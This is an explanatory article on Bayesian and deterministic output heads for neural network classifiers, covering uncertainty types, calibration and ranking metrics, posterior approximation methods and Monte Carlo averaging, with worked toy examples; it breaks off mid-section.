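# Bayesian and deterministic output heads in neural network classifiers: what sampling costs and what it adds to predictive uncertainty

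## What a classifier's confidence says and what it leaves out

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. Its last stage, the output head, produces those probabilities. Most heads are deterministic, which means that training produces one set of weights (the numbers the network multiplies its inputs by) and the same input always gets the same probabilities. A Bayesian head instead has a probability distribution over weights, and it makes a prediction by averaging the class probabilities over that distribution.

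### From an input to a probability

The backbone is everything before the head. It turns each input into a vector of numbers, called features, which the head uses. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), for example, uses as its backbone Wide ResNet-28-10, an image network that reduces each picture to 640 features. Its experiments put deterministic and Bayesian heads on the same frozen backbone.

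A toy version with two features and three classes shows all the steps. Suppose the backbone turns a photograph into the features (2, 1). The head holds two weights for each class, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. (Real heads usually add a constant per class as well.) The sum is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

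$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

| Class | Head weights | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| dog | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| fox | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest softmax value, 0.67. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also uses this definition of confidence, which is the usual one.

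The 0.67 can be read as an estimate of the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Training raises the probability of the correct class on the training examples, and the expected training loss is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. So if training has gone well, about two thirds of the photographs that the network treats like this one should show cats. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, also read softmax outputs as estimates of the true class probabilities. They add that such an estimate doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from having finite data.

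### What the training data left open

Suppose that the second feature in the toy example responds to snow, and that no training photograph had any snow in it. (Features in real networks rarely have such simple meanings.) The second feature was zero throughout training, so its weights did not affect any training prediction. Another head, with weights (1, −2) for cat, (0.5, 1) for dog and (−0.5, 2) for fox, would have fitted the training data equally well. On a snowless photograph with features (2, 0), both heads give "cat" a probability of 0.71. On the snowy photograph, the original head gives 0.67 to "cat", while the other head has logits of 0, 2 and 1 and gives 0.67 to "dog".

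A deterministic head computes its probabilities from the one set of weights that training reached. The softmax formula uses only the logits from those weights, so the 0.67 would be the same whether a million snowy photographs had constrained the weights or none had. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) write in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that standard networks yield probabilities but "no information about the confidence in these probabilities".

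Their title names two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Their example is a coin flip, for which even the best model can only give probabilities of heads and tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may well put the odds at fifty-fifty, as for the coin, but a dictionary would give the answer. In a classifier, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right weights, and it is high for the snowy photograph.

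The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data have one feature and separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a given set of input features. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the numerical split a modelling convention and not a property of the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that researchers have used each word for several different mathematical quantities, which has caused real confusion. The distinction still works for comparing heads, as long as readers don't treat a formula labelled "epistemic" as a direct measure of what more data would change.

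### Averaging over the weights

The Bayesian remedy is to consult every setting of the weights, each in proportion to how plausible the training data make it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

$x$ is the input, $y$ is a class, $D$ is the training data and $w$ is one complete setting of the weights. $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the softmax probability of class $y$ with the weights held at $w$. $p(w \mid D)$ is the posterior, the distribution over weights after training, which in practice is always an approximation. The integral averages the softmax probabilities over all possible weights, weighted by the posterior. The left-hand side is this averaged prediction, called the posterior predictive. In a fully Bayesian network $w$ covers every layer, whereas with a Bayesian head it covers only the head and the backbone stays fixed. A deterministic head amounts to a posterior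 that puts all its probability on a single $w$.

If the two toy heads were the only possible settings, and their posterior probabilities were 0.6 for the original and 0.4 for its rival, the integral would become a sum. For the snowy photograph, the averaged probability of "cat" is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.09, or about 0.44, with 0.41 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox". The original head confidently chose "cat", but after averaging "cat" is only slightly ahead of "dog". The heads agree on the snowless photograph, so averaging doesn't change the probabilities. The posterior narrows with more data, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the epistemic part of the uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data.

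This example is not a conclusive case for Bayesian heads, for two reasons. First, the averaged prediction is still a single list of probabilities, and 0.44 against 0.41 could also come from heads that all give similar probabilities because the picture is blurry. Telling disagreement from ambiguity requires looking at the predictions from individual settings as well as their average. Second, deterministic confidence works better in practice than the snow example suggests. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that it scores from 75% to 99% at detecting out-of-distribution inputs (inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain) across a range of datasets and architectures, although it has no obvious mechanism for doing so. The paper attributes this to implicit biases that make deep networks on complex tasks less confident away from the training data. Low-dimensional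 problems lack this benefit, and inputs far from the data can get very high confidence.

The integral has no exact solution for softmax, so the usual approximation averages many samples. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty methods, tests a variational Bayesian head that draws 100 samples of the logits for each input and applies softmax to each one, whereas a deterministic head applies softmax once. The extra computation may give better-calibrated probabilities, better warning of mistakes or better recognition of unfamiliar inputs, or it may improve these too little to matter. A deterministic head already provides a confidence value for all three purposes, so the Bayesian head must be compared with that value rather than with no uncertainty estimate at all.

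### Yardsticks that judge the probabilities

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable class is the correct one. It does not measure confidence, so a correct prediction with probability 0.51 counts the same as one with probability 0.99.

Calibration asks whether stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. In Guo and colleagues' illustration, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A single confident mistake therefore proves little, since one in five of those predictions ought to be wrong. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin $B_m$ counting in proportion to its size:

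$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a classifier's 100 predictions might fall into two confidence bins. The lower bin holds 20 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.45, and 10 are right, so its accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is 0.05. The upper bin holds 80 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 64 are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but these errors don't cancel because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap.

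ECE depends on the choice of bins, and, more seriously, a useless classifier can score perfectly on it. If ten classes are equally common, a program that ignores its input and always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, which matches its stated confidence. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that something similar can happen with real models. It re-examines a recalibration method that replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin, without making the results sum to one. Across seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method cut average class-wise calibration error to a seventh of its former value, but average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

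Two other scores guard against this, because they look at the whole list of probabilities and reward informative predictions as well as calibrated ones. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the toy photograph it is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 2.41 if it is a fox. NLL has no upper limit, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists instability in the face of outliers and label errors among its drawbacks: one mislabelled image with a probability near zero can dominate the average. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth,

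$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \bigl(\mathbb{1}\{y=j\} - p_j\bigr)^2,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{y=j\}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The toy photograph scores 0.18 if it shows a cat and 1.33 if it shows a fox, and no prediction can score above 2.

NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so only the true class probabilities achieve the best expected score. Resin splits the expected value of any such score into miscalibration minus discrimination (how well the predictions tell the classes apart) plus an uncertainty term that depends only on how common each class is. In his case study, the Brier score more than doubled on both datasets because the loss of discrimination far outweighed the gain in calibration. A better NLL or Brier score is therefore not enough by itself to show that calibration improved, since the gain may have come from accuracy.

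### Yardsticks that judge only the order

Many uses of confidence depend on how it ranks inputs, not on its numerical value. A hospital that lets a classifier handle clear scans and passes doubtful ones to a doctor needs the doubtful scans to rank below the clear ones, and it can set the cut-off according to how much time the doctors have. This is called selective prediction. The classifier answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the fraction of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which here is the error rate. Varying the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve, and the area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that performance on this measure depends on how well the score ranks inputs by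 likely correctness.

Suppose we rank a classifier's labels for ten photographs from most to least confident, and the sixth and tenth are wrong. Answering only the first five gives 50% coverage and zero risk. Answering six raises the risk to one in six, and answering all ten raises it to 20%. A perfect ranking would put both errors last, keeping the risk at zero up to 80% coverage.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) identifies it with the classical Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney rank statistic. The ten photographs contain eight correct answers and two errors, which gives 16 pairs of one correct answer and one error. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 13 of these pairs, so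 the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81, compared with 0.5 for chance. For recognising unfamiliar inputs, the positive cases are the out-of-distribution inputs and the score is some measure of uncertainty.

The AUROC and risk-coverage calculations used only the order of the confidence values, so halving all ten would change the ECE but neither of these results. The risk-coverage curve also depends on accuracy, because at full coverage its risk equals the classifier's overall error rate. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a better curve even if its confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones less reliably. AUROC avoids that dependence, but a higher AUROC does not guarantee better selective accuracy.

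Better calibration therefore does not necessarily help users decide which answers to trust. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) prove in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences leaves selective accuracy unchanged at every coverage. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, can slightly reorder inputs because its effect on the top probability depends on the other logits. In their tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, it consistently lowered the ECE but left the distance to a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most.

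## How a head's weights become a probability distribution

A Bayesian head needs a posterior before it can average anything. Bayes' rule gives the posterior's shape:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

$p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the weights $w$ give to the training labels. $p(w)$ is the prior, a distribution over weights that the designer picks before training. It is usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, which favours small weights. The product $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ is easy to compute for any single $w$. To turn it into a probability distribution, we divide it by its integral over every possible $w$. With softmax that integral has no exact solution, so practical methods approximate the distribution.

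The posterior over a head's weights is much easier to sample than the posterior over a whole network's weights. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* that the posterior of a single softmax layer with a Gaussian prior is strongly log-concave, so it has one peak and falls away from it in every direction, whereas the posterior of a deep network can have many peaks.

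Four methods are common for turning a head's weights into a probability distribution. The table shows each one applied to a linear head with 640 features and ten classes, which has 6,410 parameters (6,400 weights and one bias per class).

| Method | Numbers kept after training | One posterior sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | 12,820 | a separate random draw of each parameter |
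| Laplace approximation, full covariance | about 20.6 million | a joint random draw of all parameters |
| Dropout | 6,410 and a dropout rate | the trained weights, with random features set to zero |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50 samples | 320,500 | one of the 50 stored sets of weights |

### A mean and a standard deviation for every weight

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, in which each weight has its own Gaussian and is independent of the others. Training looks for the means and standard deviations that bring $q$ closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can evaluate the divergence from an unknown posterior directly, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising

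$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the training labels, averaged over $q$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. For one weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a zero-mean Gaussian prior with standard deviation $s$, the penalty is

$$\ln\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

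With $s = 1$, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.3. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the $\mu^2$ part works like weight decay, the usual training penalty on large weights. The logarithm grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, which stops the head from becoming deterministic.

In the toy example, the snow feature's weights have no effect on the first term, because no training photograph had any snow. Training therefore only minimises their penalty, which reaches zero at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = s$. The fitted distribution for those weights is the prior, as it should be when the data contain no information about them.

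Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced Bayes by Backprop, a way to train such distributions by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through a random draw, so the method writes each draw as a fixed function of $\mu$, $\sigma$ and some outside noise. A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a standard normal number $\epsilon$ for each weight.
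2. Set $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma = \ln(1 + e^{\rho})$ is positive whatever the value of the trainable number $\rho$.
3. Compute the loss $\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)$ with these weights.
4. Take the usual gradient with respect to $w$, then scale and shift it to get the gradients for $\mu$ and $\rho$.
5. Update $\mu$ and $\rho$.

For example, if $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = -1.5$, the weight is 0.7. When training uses small batches, each batch includes a share of the KL penalty, so the whole penalty counts once per pass through the data. After training, steps 1 and 2 alone produce a posterior sample.

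Each weight in a Bayesian head needs two stored numbers, $\mu$ and $\rho$, instead of one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection*, Muñoz, Huertas-García and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of head on a frozen Mistral language model to recognise manipulative text on websites. The deterministic head has 4,196,353 parameters and the Bayesian head has 8,392,706, exactly twice as many. The whole model grew by only about 0.35%, because the backbone still stores one number per weight.

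Variational training is also noisier. All the examples in a batch usually share one draw of the weights, since a separate draw for each would take too much memory and computation. An unlucky draw then pushes every example's gradient off in a related way, and a bigger batch cannot average the error out. Flipout, from Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, reduces this problem. It draws one shared perturbation $\widehat{\Delta W}$ of the mean weights and gives example $n$ its own version of it:

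$$\Delta W_n = \widehat{\Delta W} \circ r_n s_n^{\top}$$

Here $r_n$ and $s_n$ are vectors of random $+1$s and $-1$s, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. If the noise is independent across weights and symmetric around zero, flipping signs does not change its distribution, so the gradient is still right on average. For a batch of $N$ examples, the variance of the gradient is

$$\frac{\alpha}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}(\beta + \gamma)$$

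with a shared draw. $\alpha$ is the variance from single examples, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from the correlation between examples. Flipout removes $\beta$. In all the networks that Wen and colleagues examined, $\gamma$ was so small that the variance kept falling in proportion to $1/N$. Muñoz and colleagues describe flipout as free of additional computational cost, which is too generous: it needs two matrix multiplications where a shared draw needs one, and Wen and colleagues put the cost of a training step at about double.

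### A Gaussian fitted after training

The last-layer Laplace approximation does not change how the network is trained. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) stresses that it works on an already trained network, even one downloaded from the internet. The method has three steps.

The first is ordinary training with weight decay. Weight decay is mathematically the same as a zero-mean Gaussian prior, so the trained weights $\hat w$ sit at the peak of the posterior (or near it, since training rarely converges completely). The second step measures how sharply the log posterior bends at that peak. The slope there is zero, so the leading term of a Taylor expansion is quadratic:

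$$\log p(w \mid D) \approx \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat w)^{\top} H (w - \hat w), \qquad H = C + \lambda I$$

$C$ is the curvature of the training loss, summed over the training examples. $\lambda$ is the prior precision (one divided by the prior variance), and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the third step, exponentiating the quadratic gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Where the loss curves sharply, small changes to the weights make the fit much worse, so the variance is small. A posterior sample is $\hat w$ plus Gaussian noise with this covariance.

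For a softmax head the curvature has a simple form. If the other classes' weights stay fixed, the curvature for the weights of class $k$ is

$$C_k = \sum_n p_{nk}(1 - p_{nk})\, \phi_n \phi_n^{\top},$$

where $\phi_n$ is the feature vector of training example $n$ and $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the head gives it for class $k$. Suppose that the toy training set has 120 snowless photographs with features (2, 0), each with a probability of about 0.71 for "cat". The only non-zero entry of $C$ for the cat weights is then about 120 × 0.21 × 4, or roughly 100. With $\lambda = 1$, the first weight has variance 1/101, about 0.01, and the snow weight has variance 1, the same as under the prior.

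A full covariance matrix records how every weight varies with every other, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights, which is why the table gives such a large figure for a small head. A common compromise, Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC), builds the matrix from two smaller factors, one sized by the feature vector and the other by the number of classes. For the 6,410-parameter head, these factors hold about 411,000 numbers. Storing only the variances takes even less memory, but Daxberger and colleagues found that these diagonal versions performed significantly worse than KFAC on standard image benchmarks.

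### From Gaussian weights to Gaussian logits

Mean-field variational inference and the Laplace approximation both produce a Gaussian distribution over the head's weights. When the head is linear, the logits for any one input are therefore Gaussian too.

Let $w$ be the weights of one class, with mean $\bar w$ and covariance matrix $S$, and let $\phi$ be the features of the input. The backbone is deterministic, so $\phi$ is a fixed vector and the only randomness is in $w$. The logit is $z = w^{\top}\phi = \sum_i w_i \phi_i$, a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers, and such a sum is itself Gaussian. Its mean is $\sum_i \bar w_i \phi_i$ and its variance is $\sum_i \sum_j \phi_i \phi_j S_{ij}$. In matrix form,

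$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\bar w^{\top}\phi,\; \phi^{\top} S \phi\bigr).$$

*Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) uses this formula with an added noise term for regression, and the same two quantities for each class's logit in classification. Adding a feature that always equals 1 gives each class a constant term.

With two features, the variance of the logit is $\phi_1^2 S_{11} + 2\phi_1\phi_2 S_{12} + \phi_2^2 S_{22}$. Suppose the weights have mean $\bar w = (1, 0)$, variances of 0.25 and 1, and a covariance of −0.4. For $\phi = (2, 1)$, the logit has mean 2 and variance 1 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.4. For $\phi = (2, -1)$, the mean is still 2, but the variance is 1 + 1.6 + 1 = 3.6. The variances differ because the training data in this example constrain $2w_1 + w_2$ much more tightly than $2w_1 - w_2$.

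A mean-field head cannot represent that difference because it has no covariances. The independent Gaussians closest to this posterior, as measured by the KL divergence in the training objective, have variances of 0.09 and 0.36, which gives both inputs a logit variance of 0.72. This is nearly twice the correct value for the first input and a fifth of the correct value for the second.

The formula also reduces the computation needed for sampling. To draw a sample for one input, a program can draw one random number per class from the distribution of the logits instead of drawing the 640 weights behind each logit. (If the posterior has covariances between classes, the program draws the logits jointly.) The local reparameterisation trick, which Wen and colleagues describe as an alternative to flipout for fully connected layers, does this during training. Some heads, including variational Bayesian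 last layers and the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), use the Gaussian logits to avoid sampling altogether.

All of this requires a linear head, but many practical heads have a hidden layer, such as the 1,024-unit layer in Muñoz and colleagues' head. Suppose that a head has a single hidden unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function), and that the uncertain first-layer weights give the unit an input with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit then outputs exactly zero half of the time, and so does the logit that depends on it. The logit is therefore not Gaussian, because no Gaussian has half of its probability on a single value. The second layer's random weights also multiply the unit's output, and a product of two random quantities is not generally Gaussian. A program has to draw the weights of both layers and run the features through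 them, or replace the head with a linear approximation around its trained weights. Daxberger and colleagues note that this approximation is exact when only the last linear layer is Bayesian.

Last-layer Laplace can be used on a final layer of another type if its arithmetic is the same as a linear layer's. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) applies it to U-Sleep, a sleep-staging network that ends in a convolution. The convolution multiplies the features of every time window by the same weights, so it can be rewritten as an ordinary linear layer and the Gaussian fitted as usual.

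### Setting the prior precision

In the Laplace example, the variance of the snow weight was exactly $1/\lambda$, so the prior precision alone sets the uncertainty about it. The logit formula shows what this does to the "cat" logit, whose mean is 2 for both photographs:

| Prior precision λ | Logit variance, snowless photograph (2, 0) | Logit variance, snowy photograph (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 10.04 |
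| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the head's prediction for the snowy photograph is almost completely uncertain. With $\lambda = 100$, its prediction is about as confident for the snowy photograph as for the snowless one. The training data look the same in all three rows, so someone has to choose $\lambda$.

One option is to try several values and keep the one with the best likelihood on held-out data. Another is to use the training data alone and pick the $\lambda$ that maximises an estimate of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. For a head with $m$ weights, the Laplace estimate of its logarithm is, up to a constant,

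$$\log p(D \mid \hat w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|C + \lambda I| + \tfrac{m}{2}\log\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat w\|^2.$$

The last term penalizes a large $\lambda$ if the trained weights are large. The middle terms penalize a small $\lambda$, because a broad prior spreads its probability over many settings that fit badly. For the snow weight, the two middle terms cancel, and the last is zero if weight decay has shrunk the weight to zero, so the weight then has no effect on the choice of $\lambda$. The weights that the data constrain therefore determine $\lambda$, and the same value applies to the unconstrained ones.

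This inheritance is a weak point because it depends on the units of the features. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, study networks in which multiplying a feature by some number and dividing its head weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. If the toy backbone output 10 for snow instead of 1, a snow weight one tenth as large would give the same logit. But with $\lambda = 1$ the prior variance of that weight would still be 1, so the logit variance of the snowy photograph would rise from 1.04 to about 100. A single $\lambda$ cannot correct this for every feature at once.

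Pal and Rai tested the effect on last-layer Laplace heads for CIFAR-100. They made ten rescaled copies of each trained network, which left its deterministic predictions unchanged, and chose $\lambda$ separately for each copy by marginal likelihood. For ResNet-50 (a standard image network), the head's average confidence was 0.81 on the original network and 0.56 on the rescaled copies. Converting every network to one standard scaling before fitting the Gaussian removed the variation. It did not improve the heads on the original networks, whose scaling was already close to the standard one. Pal and Rai attribute this closeness partly to normalisation layers and warn that networks without them could fail with no obvious sign.

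Choosing the prior from the training data does not work for every method. Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they learned the prior's parameters during Bayes by Backprop. The prior has few parameters, so it quickly fitted the poor weights at the start of training and then kept the weights near those values. They settled on a fixed mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. A Laplace head fitted after training avoids this problem because its weights are already good when $\lambda$ is chosen.

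### Dropout left on in the head

Dropout sets a random fraction of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step, and was originally used to reduce overfitting. Leaving it on at test time makes the predictions random, and researchers often interpret the results as approximate posterior samples.

Brosse and colleagues apply dropout to the head alone. They train a network normally, run the training set through the backbone once and save the features. They then continue training the head on these features with dropout, at a rate of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. This produces a single set of weights, and each sample is the softmax computed after zeroing a fresh random selection of features. They concede that this two-stage procedure may not exactly satisfy the Bayesian theory behind dropout.

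In a linear head it is easy to see where the randomness comes from. With dropout rate $r$, and the usual rescaling of the surviving features by $1/(1-r)$, the variance of a logit is

$$\frac{r}{1-r} \sum_i \phi_i^2 w_i^2.$$

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula for dropout variance. In the toy head, "cat" has weights (1, 0), and a dropout rate of 0.5 gives its logit a variance of 4 for both the snowy and the snowless photograph, because the snow weight is zero and dropping that feature has no effect. Weight decay pushes the weights of features never seen in training towards zero, so dropout in a linear head tends to add the least uncertainty where a variational or Laplace head falls back on the prior. A dropout head can still produce useful confidence values, but the spread of its samples measures reliance on particular features more than lack of data.

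### Drawing weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It moves through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At every step, the algorithm treats the current weights as the position of a moving particle, gives the particle a random push and uses the gradient of the log posterior to simulate its path. It then accepts or rejects the end point according to a ratio of the probabilities at the start and end of the path. The integral that makes Bayes' rule hard to compute cancels out of this ratio. After discarding an initial stretch (the burn-in), the program stores the weights it visits, and each stored set is one posterior sample.

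Running HMC on a whole network takes a great deal of computation. In *Last Layer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Vellenga, Steinhauer and colleagues (2025) restricted it to the head and tested it on videos of drivers. They fine-tuned a video network with about 94 million parameters, removed its last layer, saved the 768 features for each clip and ran HMC on a new, randomly initialised head. The three datasets cover actions such as parking or turning (AIDE, with 2,898 clips, and the much smaller ROAD) and intended manoeuvres such as lane changes (Brain4Cars). For each of five random seeds, they searched over prior widths, burn-in lengths, acceptance targets, one or two chains (separate walks), and between 2 and 50 samples. They compared the method with the ordinary softmax head, an ensemble of five networks and several other last-layer methods, including Bayes by Backprop.

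With the best settings for each seed, HMC reached 89.0% accuracy on AIDE, against 87.2% for the ordinary head, and 94.0% against 92.3% on Brain4Cars. On ROAD it was slightly worse, at 70.2% against 71.6%. To test whether the heads recognized unfamiliar inputs, the researchers removed a class from training and checked whether its clips got higher uncertainty. With AIDE's rarest class removed, HMC had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.55 for the ordinary head.

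Much of the apparent advantage in that last result came from picking the best settings separately for each seed. When all five seeds used the single configuration with the best average, HMC's AUROC on the same test fell to 0.53, and Bayes by Backprop's fell from 0.95 to 0.55. In further runs with 100 seeds, no last-layer method was consistently the best.

On AIDE and Brain4Cars, drawing more samples raised the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) only a little, and the score levelled off after 5 to 10 samples. Detection of the rarest manoeuvres as unfamiliar improved slightly more before it also levelled off. Narrow priors, which hold the weights close to zero, tended to lower the F1 score.

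A second chain didn't bring consistent gains either. The chains mostly agreed on a standard convergence check, which suggests that they were exploring the same region, as Brosse and colleagues' observation about log-concavity would lead us to expect. Vellenga and colleagues recommend HMC partly because it can explore posteriors with several peaks, but the posterior of a linear softmax head with a Gaussian prior has only one, so a second chain has no other peak to find. They also tried combining features from two separately fine-tuned backbones, which sometimes made performance much worse. With a single chain, AUROC for the rare ROAD manoeuvres fell from 0.86 to 0.38.

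The plateau does not prove that five or ten samples describe the posterior well. Successive HMC samples resemble each other, and the effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would carry the same information) was low for most of the head's weights. Fifty stored heads may therefore carry far less information than fifty independent draws.

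## Why the prediction is averaged over samples, and how many are enough

A linear head with Gaussian weights gives every input a Gaussian distribution over logits, with a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The averaged prediction for class $k$ is the softmax probability averaged over that distribution:

$$\bar p_k = \int \mathrm{softmax}_k(z)\; \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu, \Sigma)\, dz$$

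The integral has no exact solution, so programs estimate it by Monte Carlo integration, which averages over random draws. In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024) describe this as still the standard method, although closed-form approximations exist.

### The average of softmax is not the softmax of the average

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference $z$ between the two logits. The probability of the first class is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose that, for some input, $z$ is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The mean-weight prediction, which sets every weight to its posterior mean, uses $z = 2$ and has a confidence of 0.88.

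The averaged prediction is less confident because the sigmoid curve flattens as it approaches 1. A draw one standard deviation above the mean ($z = 4$) gives 0.98, which is 0.10 higher than the confidence at the mean. A draw one standard deviation below the mean ($z = 0$) gives 0.50, which is 0.38 lower. Low draws therefore reduce the average more than high draws raise it. Numerical integration over the whole Gaussian gives an averaged confidence of 0.775.

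Softmax exponentiates each logit and then divides by the total. Mucsányi and colleagues show that the division prevents an exact formula, because averaging the numerator and denominator separately does not give the average of their ratio. The exponential step does have an exact average, which is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$ for a Gaussian logit with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In the binary example, with the second logit held at 0, the average exponentials are $e^{4} = 54.6$ and 1. Dividing 54.6 by their total gives the first class a probability of 0.98, which is further from the correct 0.78 than the result of ignoring the variance.

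Averaging changes the confidence in this example but not the predicted label, since both 0.88 and 0.78 favour the first class. The label also stays the same for every other binary head with Gaussian logits. The sigmoid values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1, and a Gaussian with a positive mean gives more weight to each positive $z$ than to $-z$, so the average stays above 0.5. Someone who only wants the label from such a head can skip the averaging.

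With three or more classes, averaging the weights instead of the probabilities can also change the predicted label. For the snowy photograph, the two toy heads have logits of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1) for cat, dog and fox, and averaging their probabilities put "cat" narrowly ahead. Averaging their weights in the same proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 gives logits of (1.2, 1.4, 0.4), which softmax converts to 0.37 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog". Neither prediction is very confident.

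A grid is good enough for the binary integral, and the figure of 0.775 came from one. Grids become impractical as the number of classes grows, because ten points per logit make ten billion points for a ten-class head. Random draws avoid this growth because their error depends on how much the probabilities vary between draws, not directly on the number of logits.

### The error of a Monte Carlo estimate

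To form the estimate, a program draws $S$ logit vectors $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(S)}$ from the Gaussian, applies softmax to each and averages the probabilities:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{softmax}_k\bigl(z^{(s)}\bigr)$$

The order of these steps matters because averaging the logits first and then applying softmax once would give only a noisy version of the mean-weight prediction.

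The estimate equals $\bar p_k$ on average, whatever the value of $S$. Its typical distance from $\bar p_k$ is the standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}}{\sqrt{S}},$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the class probability from one draw to the next. In the binary example sd is about 0.25, which gives the following errors:

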